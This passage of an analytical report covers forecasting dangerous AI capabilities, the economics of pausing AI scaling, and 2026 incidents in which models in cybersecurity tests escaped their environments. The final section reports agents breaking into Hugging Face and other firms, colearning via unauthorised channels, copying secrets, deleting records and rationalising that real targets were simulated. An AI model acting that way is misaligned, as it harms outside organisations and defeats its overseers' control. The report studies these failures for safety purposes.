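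The method is harder to use on dangerous tasks because evaluators need a correct solution to each problem. For a cyberattack on a practice network, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest letting the model take over partway through an attack that has already succeeded, although they haven't tried this on safety tests. For a weapon that nobody has built, no verified solution exists, and writing one would create the information that evaluators want to keep from people who might misuse it.

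### Letting the model read instead of act

Another method measures how well a model predicts an expert's solution, without asking it to produce an answer. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have the model read the solution and record its prediction at each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. The researchers calculate 10 measures of agreement with the expert, such as whether the right token was among the model's top five predictions, and weight each in eight ways, for instance by counting rare words more heavily. They use other tasks to learn how to combine the resulting 80 scores.

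They tried to predict how 18 models would rank on six difficult tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science, without using any scores from those tests. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings averaged 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. In a separate trial, they used the method to forecast accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold range of computation, with about half the error of existing alternatives.

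This method is attractive for a near-threshold system because a model that only reads cannot break into anything, so evaluators could repeat the measurement on every new model with almost no risk. But a ranking doesn't show where the threshold is. A developer might learn that model B is more capable than model A when both are far below the threshold or both are already above it. Patel and colleagues also depend on expert solutions, which raises the same difficulty for weapons.

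### How often task forecasts fail

Most abilities are less predictable than the successful trials suggest. In an earlier study (2025), Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks followed a reliable scaling law. On the others, abilities sometimes appeared abruptly, got worse as models grew, or got worse and then better. A safety team forecasting a new dangerous ability doesn't know beforehand whether that ability will follow such a law.

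They are more hopeful about loss as a predictor in their 2026 study, which relies on a finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities. This lets a developer compare designs by loss alone. The finding holds only when all the models are trained on the same data.

That is a serious restriction, because better data has been the main source of progress in at least one direct comparison. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reached the same ability with 12 times less computation, and newer recipes with 3.7 times less. They compared the models by task scores because loss wouldn't have been a fair measure across different data. A developer could freeze the data and the recipe to get a good forecast, but would then be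 forecasting a system that competitors may already have overtaken.

### When the trend itself changes

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that outsiders rarely see. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress.

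Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss fell as much in about seven weeks as the old line would have predicted for a year.

This was a failure of a trend over time, not of a scaling law. OpenAI did not publish the computation behind each model, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computation instead of date. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation: OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, someone at OpenAI who knew its plans might have forecast the change, but outsiders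 extending the published trend could not have.

The measurements may also be partly to blame. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions concerns that the chart doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, and that its shape is an artefact of the small held-out sample, though he doubts the second. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This objection is more serious for predicting a threshold from the chart, because even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't show where the threshold is.

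Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that it can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that combines many tests:

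| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet scores 12 points below o3. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Three successive releases of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, according to oaoage, and scored 130, 133 and 140.

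A forecaster who drew a line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the two models in the table that do not reason at length before answering, would have predicted a score of about 128 for o3, which is 21 points too low. On that line, a model would need a loss of 0.842 to reach o3's actual score. Reaching that loss from GPT-4o would have taken nearly three years of pretraining progress at the rate OpenAI's loss fell before 2026. A line through two points is very rough, but the size of the error shows how wrong a threshold forecast based on loss alone could be.

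A forecaster can avoid this mistake by extrapolating the capability scores themselves, but the trend in those scores has also had breaks. In an index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, the leading score rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 between March 2023 and April 2024, then reached 161.7 by April 2026. Epoch AI dates an acceleration to around the time reasoning models arrived, when developers were increasing both reinforcement learning and the computation that models use to answer.

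The acceleration also came at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and still updated, nostalgebraist (2024) finds a roughly twofold speed-up for OpenAI in 2024 and a similar one for Anthropic in late 2025. Each company's progress was close to a straight line before and after its speed-up. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because that measure allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training had not focused on those conditions.

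Capability has improved fairly smoothly while developers kept using the same methods, and much less smoothly when they adopted a new one. Developers can use small models to estimate the slope of the current trend, but not to predict when somebody will find the next method or how much it will add.

### Forecasting how a model will behave

A capable system does harm only if somebody misuses it or it acts badly by itself, so developers would also like to forecast how it is inclined to behave. The closest thing to a tested method predicts how often one model will do something rare when people use it much more. Safety tests need many attempts to estimate rare risks, and Jones and colleagues (2025), among others, have studied this problem. Attempts can also be expensive, and van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one run of AISI's network-attack test costs 3,000 to 5,000 dollars with a leading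 model. At that price, the 300 trials needed to rule out a 1 per cent rate of harm would cost around a million dollars.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict the result of many attempts from a few. The difficulty is that the chance of success varies from one request to another, and the average isn't enough to make a forecast. In each row of this example, 1 per cent of attempts succeed overall:

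| How success varies between requests | Requests that succeed at least once in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Most succeed very rarely, a few often | 22% | 37% |
| 2% succeed half the time, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

(The middle row uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, with parameters 0.1 and 9.9.)

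Kazdan and colleagues estimate this variation directly, by fitting a beta distribution to the number of successes on each request. They also spend more of their attempts on the requests that succeed least often, since those determine the success rate after thousands of attempts. They tested the method by making forecasts from a total of 10,000 attempts and comparing them with the results of 10,000 attempts on every problem. Their forecasts were at least as good as those from earlier methods for all the models and numbers of attempts they examined. Earlier researchers had fitted a straight line to logarithms of the success rate, which can give badly wrong forecasts because the early part of the curve may follow a different pattern from the later part.

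This would help a developer choose a proof load for a model that millions of people will use. However, it assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures. It also assumes that the beta distribution holds for requests that succeed so rarely that the evaluators may never have seen one succeed.

Kazdan and colleagues forecast how the same model will behave under heavier use, not how a larger model will behave. None of the methods described here has yet predicted how a larger model will be inclined to behave. This is likely to be harder than predicting ability. Training reduces loss at every model size, which is why loss follows a smooth curve, but a tendency to deceive or to exceed instructions may not move steadily in one direction. A small model may also behave well only because it lacks the ability to do otherwise. If larger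 models recognise tests and smaller ones don't, a curve fitted to the smaller ones is based on honest behaviour that the larger ones may not share. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints might one day help developers control behaviour such as cheating to obtain a reward, but so far this is only a proposal.

### How much margin a forecast needs

A developer has to keep the forecast far enough below the threshold that an ordinary forecasting error won't carry the system over it. Suppose a system becomes dangerous when it can complete half of a set of tasks, and the developer wants no more than a 1 per cent chance of crossing that threshold, as in the running example. If forecasting errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a median error of 4.3 points means a standard deviation of 6.4. The forecast must then be at least 15 points below the threshold, at 35 per cent or less.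 With a standard law's median error of 21 points, the margin would be 72 points, so no forecast could be low enough.

The 15-point margin isn't large in terms of computation. If accuracy follows the S-shaped curve used earlier, with its midpoint at the threshold, the developer would stop at about half the computation needed to reach the threshold. But large errors are more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts, and 19 comparisons are far too few to show how bad the worst forecast in a hundred would be. And if danger begins at a success rate of 10 per cent instead of 50, even a forecast of zero would leave a margin of only 10 points, so the developer would need separate evidence that errors are much smaller for low scores.

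It may be easier to think of the error as a factor of computation. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecast threshold, measured in powers of ten. To keep the chance of crossing it below a chosen limit, the developer has to divide the forecast by 10ᶻˢ, where z is 2.33 for a limit of 1 per cent and 3.09 for 0.1 per cent:

| Typical error in the forecast threshold | Divide by, for a 1% chance of crossing | Divide by, for a 0.1% chance |
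|---|---|---|
| a factor of 1.26 (s = 0.1) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| a factor of 3.2 (s = 0.5) | 15 | 35 |
| a factor of 10 (s = 1) | 210 | 1,230 |

With an error like the one in the top row, forecasting would barely restrict what the developer could build. The two invented loss curves fitted the same measurements but gave thresholds that differed by a factor of more than 60, which would put the developer closer to the bottom row. A margin of 210 would rule out most of the systems anyone would want to build.

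Better methods also reduce the margin over time. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from data and recipes multiply together, the computation needed for the same ability fell about 44-fold over six years, or by nearly half each year. At that pace, a 15-fold margin would last a little over four years, even if nobody trained with more computation. The margin also needs an allowance for reinforcement learning and better tools, in addition to the one for forecasting error, because scaling laws fitted to pretraining don't account for them.

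Evaluators already make forecasts like this. In its review of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected how long the tasks that AI agents can complete would become over the next six months, using aggressive assumptions. It judged that further development would pose low risk for the threats it considered if the trend held, but warned that it could not rule out a sharp break in the trend caused by a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computation.

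A developer can reduce the error by forecasting from models closer to the threshold. In the Delphi trial, predictions became stable once the largest model in the fit used about 0.2 per cent, or one five-hundredth, of the target's computation. If dangerous abilities were as predictable as school mathematics, developers could forecast them from models far below the threshold. Where they are less predictable, the developer would have to train a somewhat larger model, fit the law again and forecast over a shorter distance. Each repetition makes the forecast more reliable.

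## The case for stopping and waiting before an irreversible step

Training a slightly larger model to improve a forecast is harmless only if that model is still below the threshold. A developer who isn't sure of that can leave it untrained for now and study existing systems instead. The developer can still train the larger model later if the research shows it would be safe, but may be unable to undo the harm from training a dangerous one.

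Economists worked out the value of this kind of waiting in the 1970s, while studying the development of wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build there later, but it can't restore the valley after building over it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that this difference gives preservation extra value when people expect to learn more before their next decision.

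### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) give a simple version in *Option Value*. A planner can develop a tract of land now, develop it in the next period, or preserve it in both periods. The planner knows the first-period benefits, B₁, but the second-period benefits, B₂, depend on an unknown, θ, such as the medical value of a plant that grows only there. Below, 0 stands for preserved land, 1 for developed land, and E for the average over the possible values of θ.

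Developing now is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]. Learning θ later makes no difference, because the planner has no choice left.

If the planner preserves the land and learns nothing, the best plan for the second period is whichever is better on average:

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If the planner learns θ before the second period, the choice can fit the facts:

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

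The last expression can't be smaller than the one before it, because a planner who knows θ can always make the same choice as one who doesn't. The difference between the two expressions is the quasi-option value, which is the value of information to a planner who has not yet taken the irreversible step. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes it from the ordinary value of information, which doesn't assume that the planner has waited.

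Fisher and Hanemann work through a partly hypothetical case about a Mexican mountainside where a wild relative of corn grows. Plant breeders might use the plant to produce a cheaper crop. The expected future benefits are $3.1 billion if the planner develops the land and $0.76 billion if the planner preserves it. The quasi-option value is still $0.33 billion, because research might show that the plant is worth more than the development. The planner should therefore develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

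This argument assumes that the planner can learn θ without developing the land, so it changes if AI developers can learn about a dangerous system only by scaling.

### A worked example

Suppose scaling has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Waiting one period reduces whatever value remains by a tenth.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Scale now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 |
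| Wait, learn nothing, then scale | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, scale only if it is safe | 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 = 85.5 |

The quasi-option value is 85.5 − 40.5 = 45. If the developer has a chance q of learning the truth, waiting is worth 40.5 + 45q, which exceeds 45 when q is above 10 per cent.

In the running example, scaling had a negative expected value, so the developer had no reason to do it even if nothing more could be learned. Here the gain is ten times as large and the danger half as likely, so scaling looks worthwhile by expected value. But even a modest chance of learning more still makes waiting better.

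The developer doesn't need certainty from the research either. If it produces a test that detects 95 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, waiting for that test is worth 74.7. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would only have to detect 29 per cent of dangerous systems to make up for the delay.

The result depends heavily on how likely the danger is:

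| Probability of danger | Value of scaling now | Chance of learning the truth that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 99% |
| 2% | 78 | 43% |
| 5% | 45 | 10% |
| 8% | 12 | 1.7% |

If the probability of danger is above about 9 per cent, scaling now has a negative value and the developer should wait, whatever the prospects for learning. Two people who agree on the stakes, the harm from delay and the prospects for research can still disagree completely about whether to pause if one puts the danger at 1 per cent and the other at 8.

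A developer who waits one period and learns nothing faces the same choice again. Waiting longer makes sense as long as the chance of learning in the next period is above 10 per cent. If that chance is 20 per cent in each period, the wait lasts five periods on average and the whole policy is worth 61. Under this rule the developer has no fixed deadline but stops waiting if the research stalls.

### A common mistake with quasi-option value

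Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that scaling now is right only if its value exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. The simple option value is the value of being able to scale later, even without learning anything by waiting. In the worked example, scaling now is worth 45, the quasi-option value is 45 and the simple option value is 40.5. The sum is 85.5, so waiting is worth 40.5 more than scaling now. A developer who left out the simple option value would wrongly conclude that waiting makes no difference. Investment theorists often use "option value" for the net gain from waiting, so one analyst can report a quasi-option value of 45 and another an option value of 40.5 for the same decision.

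A positive quasi-option value does not by itself justify waiting. If the danger is 1 per cent and the developer has an even chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 84.6 and scaling now is worth 89. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They quote Arrow and Fisher's view that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the action's benefits, which the planner weighs against the costs as usual.

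### When the prospect of learning favours waiting

The *irreversibility effect* is the result that expecting to learn more later favours keeping options open. It holds in the two-period model, where the choice is all or nothing. But developers can also scale up by a small amount, and Hanemann found that some conclusions about option value change when partial steps are possible.

*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) gives an intuitive test for when the prospect of later information favours a smaller first step. It does if a larger first step would make that information less useful. Suppose the developer in the worked example could scale a fraction x of the way now, with gains and losses in proportion. Learning the truth later would then be worth 45(1 − x), which falls to zero as x approaches 1, so the prospect of learning it favours scaling less now.

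In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein found a more general condition. Let J(x, π) be the best result the developer can expect after a first step of size x, if the evidence then leads to beliefs π. The slope of J with respect to x is the benefit of making the first step slightly larger. Better information makes the best first step smaller or leaves it unchanged if this slope is a concave function of the beliefs (one that bends downwards), and larger or unchanged if it is convex.

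Better information favours waiting because it spreads out the beliefs the developer might hold next period. At a 5 per cent chance of danger, scaling now beats waiting by 4.5 if the developer will learn nothing. If the developer will learn the truth, its belief next period will be either 0 or 100 per cent. Scaling now is then better by 10 in the safe case and worse by 1,000 in the dangerous one, so waiting is better by 40.5 on average.

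Saving money is a case where the effect can fail. People who save more now keep more options open, since they can't later save money they have already spent. But if they will soon learn what return their savings will earn, they will be able to spend better in later years, and those who strongly prefer even spending may save less now so that they enjoy some of the benefit sooner. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, regard this as a rather special case. They also point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may hold without it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* similarly concludes that the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility.

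Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, are less confident that the prospect of learning favours caution. In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on the total consumed over time. Better science has two opposing effects. It will let people manage the problem more efficiently, so they can afford to worry less now. But it also makes their future exposure more variable, because they will respond to what they learn, and this is a reason to take more care now. The second effect wins only if

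P > 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

Here v is the utility of consumption, and primes mark derivatives. A measures risk aversion, and P measures *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future becomes more uncertain. For a standard family of utility functions, the condition holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100.

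Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. In one simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, good information cut the best level of consumption from 10 to 4. That level fell below 2 when people could not remove the toxic substance faster than it decayed. With a coefficient of 2, the effects of information and irreversibility worked against each other, and the best level could rise or fall.

An AI developer might scale faster now, expecting that later research will probably make any problems manageable. That is reasonable for harms that people can reduce afterwards, such as a flood of low-quality software, but not for a harm that would leave nobody able to use the research.

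### When waiting is irreversible too

The effect also weakens or reverses when caution closes off options. Gollier and colleagues mention an example from the economist Charles Kolstad, in which a country builds expensive pollution controls, then learns that the pollution was harmless and can't get its money back at once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that policy costs, like environmental damage, may be irreversible.

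If the developer in the worked example could scale only now, waiting would be worth nothing however much the developer learned, and scaling would be the better choice. If the developer might still be able to scale later, and was certain to learn the truth by waiting, then waiting would be better as long as the chance of losing the opportunity was below 47 per cent. A pause is therefore much easier to justify if the developer keeps its staff, data and computers than if the pause breaks up the project.

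### Risk aversion and the precautionary principle

The worked example compares average results, so even a developer indifferent to risk would wait. A risk-averse developer might also refuse to scale when it had nothing to learn by waiting, but the quasi-option value would then be zero.

Economists disagree about whether the irreversibility effect can be separated from risk aversion when the choice is not all or nothing. Gollier and colleagues doubt it because the effect of learning in their model depends on the shape of the utility function. But in that kind of function, a single number usually sets both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over time. Narain and colleagues varied the two attitudes separately in simulations of the savings problem. The irreversibility effect failed only when people were unwilling to shift spending between periods, and strong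 risk aversion alone did not make it fail. This is good evidence that, at least in the savings problem, risk aversion doesn't determine whether the effect holds.

Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. The principle applies even if nobody expects to learn more, whereas quasi-option value depends entirely on learning and sometimes favours going ahead. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, think that the irreversibility effect and aversion to unknown probabilities could each help to justify the principle. They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for instance to protect an industry from competition. An AI company that called for a pause just as its rivals were catching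 up would invite suspicion of the same motive.

### The argument for not scaling AI

The people who most want AI developers to stop argue that humanity may not get to choose any step after the next one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, writing for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that nobody should build superintelligence (ASI) until researchers have found ways to deal with the catastrophic risks, and they think this could take decades. They define ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They say bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they consider ASI an exception.

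Yudkowsky (2026), a co-founder of MIRI, compares the problem in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. In the comments on the post, one reader defines a critical try as one that is likely to prevent any further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, people may have time to send another. But if they rely on a shield close to the Earth, they find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives.

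Other researchers object that developers can learn a great deal before any critical try. Readers of the post quote Paul Christiano, who expects to learn a lot from experiments, and Sam Marks, who thinks that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this. In an earlier essay, also quoted in the discussion, he accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". The two sides disagree about whether that information will suffice when the system is powerful enough to prevent a second attempt.

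Having only one try means that a failure would be irreversible, which is one of the conditions for quasi-option value, but it doesn't make failure likely. Another reader points out that Germany also had only one try at getting past the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, and succeeded.

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. They argue that this risk is far higher than society accepts elsewhere, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They also argue that nobody can say with any certainty how a system will act in situations unlike its training, or how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

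This supports the simple rule that a developer who can't put a reliable upper limit on the risk should not scale. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,000, scaling is worthwhile if the probability of danger is below 9.1 per cent, and a rough estimate might be enough to settle that. If the loss is 100,000, the probability has to be below 0.1 per cent. A developer would need much better evidence to tell a risk of 0.05 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent, and no existing test or forecast comes close to providing it for a near-threshold system. The rule is therefore persuasive for catastrophic harms but much too strict for ordinary ones, where it would hold back many useful systems by requiring unnecessary proof.

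Critics reject the premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, calls its argument "a daisy chain of thought experiments". If the critics are right and the danger is 1 per cent or less, waiting is rarely worthwhile in the worked example. Kraus (2025) reviews the same book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Such questions are a good reason to doubt that disaster is certain, but they also make waiting valuable if researchers can settle them in the meantime.

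### What waiting costs

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would have serious drawbacks. People would go without useful new AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, the halt would harm industry and financial markets, and the powers needed for enforcement could help authoritarian governments. But Scher and colleagues argue that racing ahead is more dangerous. Under their proposal, people could also keep using existing AI, so they would lose only the benefits of systems that nobody has built yet.

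How long a halt remains worthwhile depends on how much value each year of delay removes. Suppose the danger is 5 per cent and the truth is certain to come out at the end of the wait. If each year removes a tenth of the remaining value, a wait of up to seven years is better than scaling now. If each year removes 3 per cent, the limit is 24 years. So a halt of several decades is hard to defend on these numbers. At a danger of 10 per cent, however, scaling now is worth −10, and a wait of any length is better. Scher and colleagues can defend a very long halt because they believe the danger is at least that high.

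Some opponents stress that delay can be fatal too, since people who die during a halt would miss any cures that advanced AI brings. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent. Even if a safe superintelligence could prevent every one of those deaths, which is an extreme assumption, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die waiting if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 of a percentage point. On the same assumption, a halt of more than about 13 years would lead to more deaths among those people than a 10 per cent chance of extinction would on average. Advocates of a long halt can answer that extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept a far longer delay.

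Another objection is that computing power and better methods accumulate during a pause, so developers could make a larger jump when it ends, with fewer intermediate systems in which to notice warning signs. Suppose waiting raises the danger of the next step from 5 to 8 per cent. Waiting without learning anything is then worth 10.8 instead of 40.5, and the chance of learning something must be about 48 per cent, rather than 10, to justify the wait. A pause in training is therefore a poor choice unless somebody uses the time for safety research.

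Scher and colleagues try to prevent such a jump by restricting research as well as training. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could build more capable systems without exceeding the limit. Inspectors would track new AI chips and check their use, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 powerful H100 chips outside a monitored site. But chip production could continue, so a large stock of computing power might be available when the halt ended. Developers would then have to resume in small steps and leave much of it unused at first.

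## How much harm tests have done so far

Testing hard makes sense only if test hazard is low, or if good containment can make it low. Until recently, people on both sides of the debate had to guess whether either was true. In 2026, four leading AI developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of these tests were versions of capture the flag, an exercise in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text.

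### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the harm came from a research model that the company did not intend to release.

OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that the evaluators reduced the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests and left out the filters that block such activity in its products. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they also let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it did not run them on this test.

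Agents left the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also used four accounts on other services. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), a Hugging Face employee said that any destructive commands the agents gave the company's cloud systems were only simulated.

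Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the break-in ended. There had been signs much earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, staff made repairs and the tests resumed on 7 July.

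OpenAI had warnings weeks before the accident and kept testing. This is a serious problem for the argument that evaluators can test safely by stopping at the first warning. OpenAI's later analysis found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI also learned that agents in separate trials may interact. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed.

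The earlier calculations treated each trial as an independent chance of an accident. But when agents share what they find, one agent's success can give hundreds of others the same access. The hazard then depends on both the total number of trials and how many agents run at once.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described what it had found by the end of July, and Anthropic later added a fourth incident and a fuller analysis. In all four, a model was playing capture the flag in a fictional setting built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left access open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that prevent misuse of its public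 models for cyberattacks.

| Model | What it did to outside organisations | How it reacted to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems | Had tried to abandon the task but couldn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied one company's user data and passwords, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
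| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The earliest of the first three incidents went unnoticed for about three months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed some records. When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed them.

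In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It revised this judgment after rerunning the models from various points in the records with altered evidence. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

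The research model may also have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. A single run in which a model stops is therefore weak evidence that it would stop again.

### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company during cybersecurity testing. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, made changes to the other company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, which cites the news site The Information. Meta promised a full retrospective. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who was surprised that the developers had taken so long to detect such behaviour and had not monitored their models in real time.

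Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a capture-the-flag exercise whose fictional target had the same name as a real company. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies. It reportedly took no information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. The outside tester told the developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins publicly only in September, after a newspaper had reported them. It had felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

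Published details of the Meta and Google cases are sparser than those from OpenAI and Anthropic, particularly on which safeguards the testers had reduced.

### Estimating test hazard from these cases

None of these tests caused severe, irreversible harm. Nobody can take back data that an agent has copied, but the organisations could replace stolen passwords and rebuild damaged systems.

Outsiders can't calculate the industry's accident rate because developers don't publish how many tests they run. The list of accidents is probably incomplete too. California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

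The rate of harmful runs in Anthropic's published figures depends on which records one counts. Its first review found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search of roughly 481 million records, which included training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, found seven harmful runs, or about one in 69 million.

The test hazard, h, covers only severe harm from dangerous systems, so neither rate measures it. If none of these models could have caused such harm, even a million runs without incident would be no evidence about a model that could.

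The absence of a catastrophe would not be very reassuring even if all 141,006 runs had been independent trials of a dangerous system. By the 3/r rule, the hazard would then be below about 1 in 47,000 per run. At that limit, the earlier programme of 690 trials could have a total hazard of 1.5 per cent, about twice what was acceptable for a loss of 10,000.

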